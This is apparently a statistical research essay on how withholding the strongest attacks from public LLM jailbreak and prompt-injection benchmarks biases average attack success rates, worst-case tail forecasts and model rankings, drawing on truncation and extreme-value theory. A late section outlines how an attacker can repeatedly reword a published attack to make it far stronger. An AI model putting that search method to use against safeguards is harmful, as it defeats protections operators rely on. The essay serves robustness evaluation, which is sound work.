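In the example so far, the benchmark's makers removed the attacks that were strongest against the model being tested. In practice, they measure attack strength on a panel of other models, so removing the strongest attacks changes the tested model's average only to the extent that strength against the panel correlates with strength against that model.

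Economists met a similar problem in studies of women's wages. A researcher sees wages only for women who have jobs, and the decision to take a job depends partly on the wage. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that this kind of bias acts like a variable missing from the analysis, and gave a simple way to estimate it. For benchmarks, let $X$ be an attack's strength against the new model and $Z$ its score on the rating panel. The makers publish an attack only if $Z$ is below $c$. If $X$ and $Z$ follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the expected strength of a published attack is

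$$E[X \mid Z < c] = \mu - \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{\Phi(\alpha)}.$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of $X$ over all attacks, and ρ is the correlation between $X$ and $Z$. The cut-off, α, is measured in standard deviations above the panel's mean score. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of α, which equals the share of attacks published. When the makers withhold 5% of attacks, α is 1.645 and the ratio φ/Φ is 0.109. When they withhold half, the ratio rises to 0.80.

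With the Beta example's mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.09, the formula gives these values for a filter that removes 5%:

| Correlation ρ between panel score and strength on the new model | Mean of published attacks on the new model | Mean of withheld attacks on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The normal curve is only an approximation here. With the skewed Beta distribution and a correlation of 1, the exact means are 0.087 and 0.355, so the formula understates the effect of the filter. But the pattern in the table holds either way. The bias is proportional to ρ, so it is zero when ρ is zero.

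If the attacks' measured strength during filtering were uncorrelated with their strength against a new model, the published average would be fair for that model, because the makers would in effect have withheld attacks at random. But the filter would also fail at its purpose, because the public set would contain the same proportion of attacks dangerous to that model as the full set. A filter that works well against misuse of a model therefore biases that model's public score.

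The evidence suggests that ρ is usually positive but varies between models. On b3's 210 strong attacks, Bazinska and colleagues found similar average vulnerability for the seven panel models and for models outside the panel, so attacks that were strong against the panel were also strong against other models, at least those of roughly the same generation. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked the strategies by success against different groups of models. One strategy, which imitates the model's own reasoning, ranked in the top three for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight models. Some other strategies worked unusually well on the open-weight models but did not rank near the top overall. Attacks that rely on such strategies might score high on one panel and low on another.

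A developer with a new model can't measure ρ directly, because that would require running the withheld attacks. The correlation among the published attacks only approximates ρ, because their panel scores cover a narrower range. In the normal example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.46 after the makers removed the top 5%, and removing more attacks would widen the gap.

If the makers publish each attack's panel score, the developer can partly correct for the missing attacks. To do this, it runs the public attacks on the new model and plots the model's results against those scores. If the relationship is a straight line, removing the attacks with high panel scores doesn't change its slope, so the developer can extend the line above the cut-off and estimate how the withheld attacks would do. The published data can't show whether the line continues above the cut-off, and the Arena's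 transfer results give a reason to doubt that it does.

### Why reweighting can't restore the missing attacks

Survey researchers often deal with an unrepresentative sample by giving some answers more weight. If young people were half as likely as older people to reply, each young person's answer counts twice. In general, researchers weight each item by one divided by its chance of appearing in the sample.

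This would work for a benchmark whose makers published a few strong attacks at random. If they released all 950 weak attacks from the example and a random 5 of the 50 strong ones, each published strong attack would count as ten, because it had a one-in-ten chance of publication. The weighted average would be right on average, with a typical error of only about 0.001.

Under a strict cut-off, a strong attack has zero probability of publication, so its weight would be one divided by zero. Reweighting the published attacks cannot help, because none of them are strong attacks. Any weighted average of values below 0.28 is also below 0.28, while the withheld attacks average 0.355.

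Weighting by category has the same weakness. If the filter removed more email attacks than coding attacks, a tester could give the remaining email attacks extra weight to restore the original mix. That would correct the balance between categories, but the extra weight would go to weak attacks, which don't represent the strong ones that the makers withheld.

### When the full distribution is recoverable

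With no data above the cut-off, any estimate of the full distribution depends on assumptions about its shape and the selection rule. The strongest mathematical results are for normal distributions. Daskalakis and colleagues cite work from the 1940s by Harold Hotelling and John Tukey, who showed that the mean and variance inside any visible region determine those of the whole distribution. That result assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, two very different distributions can look almost alike within a small visible region, as their 2018 paper illustrates with a thousand points from each of two such distributions.

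Daskalakis and colleagues proved that recovery is still practical if the analyst knows the selection rule well enough to check whether any given value would have been visible. Their algorithm can estimate the mean and spread of the whole distribution to any accuracy. For $d$ variables and an error of ε, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as with complete data. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) reaches a similar result for fitting lines, although the number of samples needed can also grow exponentially as the conditions get worse. Similarly, in the Beta example, truncation at a known cut-off halves the information when 5% of attacks are missing, and leaves less than a thousandth of it when 90% are.

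The same researchers also proved that recovery can be impossible when the rule is unknown and unrestricted. If a share $\alpha$ of the distribution is visible, even infinitely many samples can't guarantee an estimate within $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the truth. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the estimated and true distributions give to any event. The proof takes two partly overlapping normal curves and thins out each, point by point, until only the overlap remains. The visible data are then identical, so no method can tell which curve they came from.

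For a filter that leaves 95% of the attacks visible, this limit is 0.025. An error that large is 25 times the probability of 0.001 that matters to someone interested in the strongest attack in a thousand.

The rules in that proof are deliberately erratic, and a benchmark maker would normally use a simpler one. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) shows that an analyst can recover a normal distribution without knowing the rule, as long as the rule comes from a sufficiently simple family. The number of samples needed grows with the family's complexity, and the paper constructs a complex family for which that number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

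*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) extends the approach to some other distributions, including the exponential, and gives fast methods for simple truncation rules, such as a range on each variable. The Beta example becomes exponential after the change of scale, and a cut-off is a simple rule, so a reader could recover its full distribution without being told the cut-off.

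All these results assume a known family of distributions, and nobody has shown that attack strengths belong to one. *A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities* (2021) drops that assumption and extends the visible part of the curve with polynomials, but it still requires the curve to continue smoothly. If the strong attacks formed a separate cluster, using a technique that none of the weak ones use, the extrapolation would be wrong and nobody could detect the error from the published data.

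Knowing the rule doesn't always help either. The Arena's rule is public and applies to yes-or-no results, since each attack either beat a given model or failed. Earlier work on recovery from such data required that enough of the data survive the filter and that the surviving items be well connected. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026) looks for ways to relax both conditions. Roughly, items are well connected if changing one result often gives another item that the filter would also have let through. The Arena's 95 attacks fail this condition for every closed model, because changing any attack's result against one of these models from "failed" to "succeeded" would put that attack outside the public set. Since all 95 failed against every closed model, their results contain no information about how often other attacks would beat those models.

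### What successes and failures prove

A successful attack from a filtered set is solid evidence of a weakness, whatever the makers withheld. If a published attack beats a new model in five runs out of five, a tester can be 95% confident that its strength against that model is at least 55%, because a weaker attack would do this less than one time in twenty. The strongest existing attack must be at least as strong. This confidence level holds only if the tester chose the attack before those five runs, because trying 95 attacks and reporting only the luckiest will overstate its strength.

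Failures are much weaker evidence, even on an unfiltered set. Suppose a tester draws 95 attacks at random from a large collection, runs each once and sees no successes. If a share $p$ of such attempts would succeed, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{95}$. This equals 0.05 when $p = 0.031$, so the tester can be 95% confident that the attack success rate over the whole collection is at most 3.1%.

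This bounds only the average, so the collection could still contain a very strong attack. Suppose 3% of the attacks in the collection always succeed and the rest never do. A random sample of 95 attacks would miss all the successful ones about 6% of the time, and an attacker who knew one of them would succeed every time.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent, but contest entries are often copies of each other. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant or a very few. If 95 attacks were only 20 different ones with small changes in wording, a run without successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 14% instead of 3.1%.

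The bound does not apply to the closed models that the organisers used to filter the Arena's 95 public attacks, because the selection rule guaranteed that none of these attacks would succeed against them. A random draw of 95 attacks from the full set would have been far more informative. The chance of seeing no successes would have been about 2 in 10^25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack success rate was 45%, and about 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, where it was 2.5%.

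New runs on the same closed models would provide real data, but only about the released attacks. If all 95 failed again against one of these models, the tester could say with 95% confidence that their average strength against that model was below 3.1%. This bound would not apply to the attacks that the organisers left out because they had worked.

If a model was not used in the filter, the tester can learn slightly more from zero successes. The 3.1% bound then applies to all attacks that would pass the same filter, provided the 95 attacks tested are a fair sample of them.

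## How removing strong attacks changes worst-case estimates

A tester has to extrapolate to say anything about attacks stronger than those on a list. Engineers do this when they use 50 years of river levels to estimate how high the water rises once in 1,000 years. They use *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates rare large values from the largest values observed. A filtered set lacks those values, so filtering distorts estimates of the worst case far more than estimates of the average.

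### The mathematics of large values

Averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve, whatever distribution the measurements came from. Maxima have a similar law. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If its distribution settles down at all as $n$ grows, after suitable shifting by $b_n$ and rescaling by $a_n$, it settles into a single family:

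$$P\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le y\right)\to \exp\left(-(1+\xi y)^{-1/\xi}\right).$$

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the *shape parameter*. It also appears in a second law, which is more useful in practice because it draws on several large values instead of only the largest. Above a high threshold $u$, the amount by which values exceed the threshold approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

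$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly large values become rare. If ξ is positive, they become rare slowly and have no upper limit, as with some insurance losses. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed the *endpoint*, $u+\sigma/|\xi|$. Attack strength is a probability, so its ξ can't be positive and its endpoint is at most 1.

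An analyst fits the generalized Pareto parameters ξ and σ to the $k$ largest of $n$ values, then uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of values beyond those observed. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 attacks, strengths follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, whose upper tail fits the generalized Pareto law exactly, with ξ = −1/9 and an endpoint of 1. If the analyst uses the 50 strongest attacks, the threshold is 0.283 and σ is about 0.080. From the fitted curve, the analyst can then estimate that one attack in 10,000 exceeds a strength of 0.64, even though the benchmark contains only 1,000 attacks.

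A real fit would be less exact. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the large-sample standard error of ξ as $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.13 here. With 50 values, the analyst couldn't reliably tell a tail that stops at 1 from one that never stops, even if no attacks had been removed.

### Forecasting the strongest attack from weaker ones

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) is the best-known application of these ideas to language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before release, and users then send it billions. The paper aims to predict from the small test how dangerous the worst of the later prompts would be.

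They start from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For an attack, this is the same thing as attack strength. A prompt that fails in a single test may still have a probability of 0.001, so these probabilities carry information even when every test comes back clean. The researchers put them on a new scale,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

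which stretches out both ends of the range from 0 to 1. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, a half becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.

They then assume that ξ is zero on this scale. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ, which we can call $S(\psi)$, is close to a straight line for high scores:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b, \qquad a<0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. One prompt in $n$ exceeds a score of $-(\log n+b)/a$, and undoing the change of scale converts this score back to a probability. Their assumption that ξ is zero is a guess, motivated by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. They say future work could test how well the other extreme-value distributions fit.

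For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their method used only the ten highest probabilities in each sample. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model to all the sampled probabilities.

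| What they forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal model's were too low 72% of the time. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts noticeably improved the line's forecasts but barely improved the log-normal model's, presumably because ordinary prompts dominate the log-normal fit and provide little information about extreme ones.

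An estimate that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful when the probabilities are tiny, as most of these were. To save computing time, the researchers had measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is much lower than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, and the average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. That test is more relevant to attack success rates.

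The method requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, but they warn that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

### What happens when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the errors in this forecast to three sources. The first is noise in the ten highest scores, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed but that appears in later use. In that case the fitted line describes only the common kinds of prompt, and the forecast is too low.

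Under-prediction also occurred on real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer to such a prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Another of their experiments roughly imitates a filtered benchmark. The researchers gave a model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When they fitted the line only to prompts from the mildest family and forecast the results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Publishing only weak attacks creates the same mismatch between the attacks used to fit the line and those being forecast.

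Their remedy was to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model so that its results on the test would predict its results in the deployment. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and by a factor of 58.7 in the version with the mild test prompts. A gentler form of training, which barely changed the model, cut the error by a factor of 4.4. But both forms of training need examples of the dangerous prompts, which a developer with only a filtered set doesn't have.

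Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed a different obstacle, the large number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. They gave several models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the number of tries, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal parameters.

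They then used the estimates to predict the worst case on new requests. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the 7,725 texts at random, so nearly every "new" request was a rewording of one they had already measured.

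### What a filter does to the tail

Suppose the makers of the Beta(1,9) benchmark withhold their 50 strongest attacks, whose values the extreme-value fit used. An analyst who applies the same method to the public set then has to use the next 50 values, which lie between 0.226 and 0.283.

The tail that an analyst observes in the published attacks depends mostly on the cut-off. Over a short enough range just below the cut-off, the density of attacks hardly changes, so their strengths are spread almost evenly. An even spread up to a hard limit is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = −1. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2016) states the general result that a tail cut at a fixed point has ξ = −1, with the cut-off as its endpoint. This result doesn't depend on how strong the missing attacks were. It requires only that the density of attacks is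 positive at the cut-off.

The table applies three methods to the example, with every attack placed at its typical strength.

| Estimate | From all 1,000 attacks | From the 950 published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ξ, fitted to the top 50 | −0.11 | −0.73 |
| Endpoint, from the same fit | 1 | 0.29 |
| Strength that one in 10,000 exceeds, from the same fit | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| The same strength, from Jones and colleagues' line | 0.66 | 0.30 |
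| Chance that the best of 1,000 new attacks exceeds 0.5, from Angell and colleagues' formula | 86% | 0% |

With all the attacks, every method gives an estimate close to the true value of 0.64 for the one-in-10,000 attack. With only the public attacks, every estimate is near the publisher's cut-off of 0.28, and the two fits exceed it only slightly. With only the top ten published attacks, ξ would be −0.92, closer to the theoretical −1. The estimates from public attacks therefore reflect the publisher's filter rather than the model's robustness.

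The last row is the most misleading. In the public set, the share of attacks at or below 0.5 is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the formula gives zero risk for any number of new attacks.

The analyst could not tell from the output that the strongest attacks were missing. A second sample from the same filtered population would give almost the same endpoint, so the estimate would look precise. The usual standard error for ξ makes this worse, because it is valid only for ξ above −1/2 and equals zero at ξ = −1.

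Testing more prompts improves a worst-case estimate only if the strongest attacks haven't been filtered out of the source. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) considers a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of catching. The paper suggests oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. A filter instead removes the riskiest prompts, and reweighting can't correct for that because those prompts are no longer in the sample.

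### When the cut-off is on a panel's scores

In practice, benchmark makers withhold attacks based on their scores against a panel of models. An attack that scored poorly against the panel may still work well on a new model. The filter therefore removes only some of the attacks that are strong against the new model, so that model's results on the public set have no sharp limit.

How many of the strongest attacks on a new model are withheld depends on ρ, the correlation between an attack's panel score and its strength on that model. Suppose the two are jointly normal and the benchmark's makers withhold the 5% of attacks that score highest on the panel. The middle column below gives the share of the strongest 0.1% of attacks on the new model that stay public. The last column gives the strength exceeded by the top 0.1% of *published* attacks, in standard deviations above the mean of all attacks.

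| Correlation ρ | Share of the most dangerous attacks still public | One-in-1,000 strength in the public set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, half of the most dangerous attacks remain in the public set, and a worst-case estimate from it would be only a little low. At 0.9, almost none remain. As with the average, a filter that guards better against misuse of a model also distorts that model's results more.

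A gradual cut-off is harder to detect than a sharp one. Attack strengths don't cluster just below a limit, so the estimated shape parameter ξ doesn't approach −1, and the tail just looks lighter than it is. Someone who didn't know about the filter would think the set of attacks was ordinary and the model fairly robust.

Statisticians have studied a related problem in which every value has its own random cut-off. *On the estimation of the extreme value index for randomly right-truncated data* (2015) deals with data in which a value $X$ appears only if it is no larger than a second random quantity $Y$. For heavy tails, the shape of the original tail follows from two shapes that the analyst can measure:

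$$\frac{1}{\xi_{\text{original}}}=\frac{1}{\xi_{\text{observed}}}-\frac{1}{\xi_{\text{cut-offs}}}.$$

A panel filter fits this form if each attack is given its own cut-off. If the panel's limit is 0.75 and an attack does 0.1 better on the new model than on the panel, its cut-off on the new model is 0.85. A developer could calculate these cut-offs for the published attacks if the makers released their panel scores. But the method assumes that values and cut-offs are independent, and there is little reason to think they are. An attack that is unusually strong on the new model will also tend to beat its panel score by more, so its cut-off will tend to be higher. The method also assumes tails without an upper limit, so strengths would first have to be converted to a different scale.

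### Methods for repairing a truncated tail

If the cut-off is sharp, an analyst can build it into the fit. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska did this in 2006 for the Pareto distribution, in which the share of values above $w$ is proportional to $w^{-\alpha}$ (so ξ = 1/α). Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, set out the method and extend it. Without truncation, the usual estimate of 1/α is $H$, the average amount by which the logarithms of the top $k$ values exceed the logarithm of the threshold. Truncation removes the largest values, so $H$ comes out too small. The corrected α solves

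$$H=\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{R^{\alpha}\log R}{1-R^{\alpha}},$$

where $R$ is the threshold divided by the largest observed value. The second term is negative and accounts for what is missing.

The correction can be large. One of the paper's examples uses the death tolls of 124 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people. Based on the 21 deadliest, the ordinary estimate of α is 0.90 and the corrected one is 0.43. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so up to some limit, very deadly earthquakes are much more common than the ordinary fit suggests.

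The 2016 paper by Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens extends the approach to lighter tails, with ξ down to −1/2, a range that includes the Beta(1,9) example. It also gives an estimator for the odds of truncation, which is the share of values removed divided by the share kept. In a benchmark, multiplying these odds by the number of published attacks would give the number withheld, so a reader could in principle estimate that number even if the makers never disclosed it.

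Their diamond example is a close parallel. Recovering diamonds from ore tends to miss large stones, which end up on the waste heap, and the owner wants to know whether the heap is worth mining again. From the sizes of the recovered stones, Beirlant and colleagues put ξ at about 0.5 and the odds at about 0.02. They estimate that, before the losses, one stone in 100 was larger than 120 carats.

An analyst can also test for truncation by fitting a curve to the top $k$ values and calculating how many of $k$ draws from that curve should exceed the largest value observed. Without truncation, this number is usually around one. If it is above 3.0, the analyst can reject "no truncation" at the 5% level. For the top 50 published attacks in the Beta example, the true curve gives 25.

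These methods need a lot of data from well below the cut-off, because values just below it are spread almost evenly whatever distribution they came from. Beirlant and colleagues find that the variance of their estimates grows without limit as the threshold approaches the cut-off. In their simulations with 500 observations from a Pareto distribution, the new estimator of ξ had as small an error as the standard ones only when it used the 200 or more largest observations.

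The Beta example allows an exact calculation. Suppose a reader knows the cut-off and that the distribution is Beta(1, β), but has to estimate β from the strongest published attacks.

| Published attacks used | Standard error of β (true value 9) | One-in-10,000 strength, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 6.4 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Top 200 | 1.5 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Top 500 | 0.7 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
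| All 950 | 0.4 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

The standard error would be 1.3 with the top 50 attacks from the unfiltered set. Filtering makes the same number of attacks about 25 times less informative.

Using all 950 values works here because the Beta curve has the same form throughout its range. In general, though, extreme-value theory holds only for the largest values, so it doesn't justify including ordinary ones. The analyst has to choose between a few values near the top, which hardly constrain the curve, and many values further down, which may follow a different curve from the missing ones.

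The public sets don't meet the other requirement either, that the attacks be a random sample of all those below the cut-off. If the public b3 attacks are the set described in the paper's appendix, they are the best remaining attacks for each agent and defense level, and that selection alone would cluster them near the cut-off. The Arena's 95 attacks have only yes-or-no results on each model, so there are no measured strengths to fit a curve to.

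### Attackers who search

Even with complete data, all these methods treat future attacks as random draws from the same population as past ones. This can be a fair approximation for ordinary users' inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that estimating a probability requires an explicit, reproducible distribution over inputs. Researchers can supply one by sampling old conversations or by having a model write prompts. An attacker's distribution is much less clear, because attackers look at the results of earlier attempts and try something better.

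In 2018, researchers in image recognition argued about how to estimate worst-case robustness. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can fool an image classifier, so a natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change that works. Running attacks gives only an upper bound on that size, since a better attack might need a smaller change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score meant to estimate a lower bound without running any attack.

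CLEVER estimates how fast a classifier's output can change near a given picture. Suppose the correct label leads its nearest rival by 2 points, and no small step near the picture can shrink that lead faster than 4 points per unit of distance. Then any change that flips the label must have a size of at least 0.5. The fastest rate is hard to find because there are too many nearby pictures to check. CLEVER therefore samples some at random, records the steepest rates, and uses extreme-value theory to estimate the maximum.

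Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample. It starts with a classifier that is easy to fool and rounds its inputs to a fixed set of levels, so that its output changes in steps. The rate of change is zero on the flat part of each step, where almost every random point lands. CLEVER therefore measures no change at the points it samples and rates the classifier as extremely robust, even though the rounding has barely altered the classifier's behavior and an attacker can fool it as before.

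CLEVER's theory applies only to functions without sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in this example with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in 10,000 of the range of a single input, 1,000 random samples miss all of them about 90% of the time, and narrower ramps can bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can accidentally have the same effect.

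Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They combined the score with a technique that replaces a step function with a smooth approximation when calculating rates of change. They say this lets CLEVER measure the "intrinsic" robustness of networks whose inputs pass through such a function, and they demonstrated it on a large image classifier.

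The reply deals with staircases the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew what was hiding the steep parts and could remove it. He still objected that the method fails silently, so a user can't tell whether a good score reflects a robust model or a failed measurement. The extension doesn't fix this, and I see no way that random sampling alone could. Extreme-value theory can extrapolate from the steep places in a sample to slightly steeper ones, but it can't detect a region the sample missed.

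Rewording a request can sharply change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most successful rewording. An attacker who tries 25 variants and keeps the most successful one is already searching for a stronger attack, and can continue by rewording that variant.

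An attacker who repeatedly rewords a published attack can find much stronger attacks than random sampling is likely to produce. In the Beta example, an attack at the cut-off fails 72% of the time. If each round of 25 rewordings yields one that halves the failure rate, then after three rounds, or 75 attempts, the attack fails 9% of the time and succeeds 91%. Only about one in 2.7 billion random draws from the full, unfiltered Beta distribution is that strong. The halving is invented, and real searches often stall. But this search started from the strongest attack the makers would publish, so a filtered set can give an attacker a starting point while giving an analyst almost no warning of how strong the final attack might be.

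Testers can also search for failures themselves, but Jones and colleagues note that this errs in both directions. A search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss real ones because it covered the wrong area or got stuck. Finding rare failures is hardly an error when estimating worst-case robustness, since a determined attacker would want to find them too.

A tester can also combine the two approaches by treating one complete search, with a fixed budget, as a single draw. The tester would run the same search many times from different starting points, record the strongest attack from each run, and extrapolate to a larger number of runs. The draws would then be independent and come from one distribution, as the theory requires. The forecast would hold for an attacker who runs the same search more times, but not for one who has a better method.

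## Whether rankings of models and defenses survive the filter

Many people use a benchmark only to compare models. A company choosing between two models for its email assistant wants to know which is harder to attack, and may not mind if the published success rates are too low for both. A filtered set would serve that company well if removing the strong attacks lowered every model's rate but didn't change their ranking.

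### When the order survives

There are good reasons to expect the rankings to survive. Every model faces the same attacks, and safety training tends to help against many attacks at once, so models that resist weak attacks usually resist strong ones too. When Bazinska and colleagues split b3's results by level of defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model at all three levels. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR in the live contest and in the replay of successful attacks.

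The condition for a stable order can be stated exactly. Sort the attacks into bands by their score on the rating panel, and let $m_A(s)$ be the average strength of the attacks in band $s$ against model A. If $w_s$ is the share of the published attacks in that band, the model's ASR on the public set is

$$\text{ASR}_A=\sum_s w_s\,m_A(s).$$

The filter changes the weights $w_s$, but these weights are the same for every model. So if $m_A(s)\le m_B(s)$ in every band of attack strength, model A does at least as well as model B whichever bands the makers withhold.

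If they don't, the filter can decide which model comes first. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks and its makers withhold the ten strongest:

| ASR | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 weak, public attacks | 4% | 6% |
| 10 strong, withheld attacks | 80% | 40% |
| All 100 attacks | 11.6% | 9.4% |

Model A looks safer on the public set, but B is safer on the full set. If strong attacks made up less than about 5% of the full set, A would have the lower average attack success rate there too, although an attacker with a strong attack would succeed twice as often against A as against B.

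Ranking models by the best attack on each requires a stricter condition. Model A must resist every attack at least as well as model B, because one attack that works only on A is enough to reverse the order.

### How b3's makers tested their ranking

Bazinska and colleagues tested how much b3's ranking depended on their choice of attacks by rebuilding the attack set in several ways and comparing the new rankings with the original. The most relevant version here is the low-quality set with the 0.75 cut-off, which is probably the set they published. They also tried a larger set, a stratified set (one that draws attacks from separate groups), and scoring by the best attack instead of the mean.

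They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the number of places model $i$ moves, it is

$$\rho_{\text{rank}}=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The paper plots the correlation for each version but gives only two values in its text. The correlation is 0.75 for the changes to the attack selection, higher than 97% of random rankings would score, and 0.57 for attacks that a language model had adapted to new imaginary agents, higher than 90%. The adapted attacks were also much weaker than the originals, so the lower figure may reflect weaker attacks as well as different agents.

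Bazinska and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust to changes in the attack selection, but add that attack quality had "the largest impact". Both can be true because none of the changes reordered the ranking much, although the one most like a public filter probably altered it the most.

The percentages suggest that this test covered about seven models rather than all 34 in the benchmark. Random rankings of seven models reach a correlation of 0.75 about 3% of the time and 0.57 about 10% of the time, which matches the reported figures. With 34 models, random rankings would reach 0.57 less than 0.1% of the time.

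Even with a correlation of 0.75, a ranking of seven models can lead to serious mistakes. For example, the correlation is 0.75 if the fourth-safest model moves up to first, the three above it each drop one place, and the two least safe models swap. A buyer who picked the top model from the new ranking would get the fourth-safest.

A high correlation over many models can hide large changes in order at the top. If the five safest of 34 models finished in reverse order and the rest kept their places, the correlation would still be 0.99. Most of that agreement would come from separating good models from bad ones, which is little help to someone choosing among the best few.

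The confidence intervals in b3's ranking don't account for the choice of attacks. Bazinska and colleagues calculated them by resampling the five repeated runs of each attack while keeping the set of attacks fixed. The intervals therefore show how much a score might change if someone ran the same 210 attacks again, but not how much it might change with a different set.

A filter could also change the rankings by changing the mix of tasks. Bazinska and colleagues found that a model's relative security varies with the type of task, such as revealing hidden instructions or misusing a tool. If a filter removed most of the attacks on tool use, models that are weak against those attacks would move up. The low-quality set avoids much of this problem because it has the same number of attacks for each agent as the main set, but the rule for the Arena's 95 public attacks has no such quota.

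Users can't easily check how well the public attacks reproduce b3's ranking. The Inspect Evals documentation lists no model scores on those attacks, so there is no public ranking to compare with the paper's.

### Gemini's place in the Arena

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust model in the Arena's live contest, but not when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks. In the replay, its attack success rate was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The eight-point gap between Gemini and Qwen is too large to be due to chance with this many attacks, although the main pattern in the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

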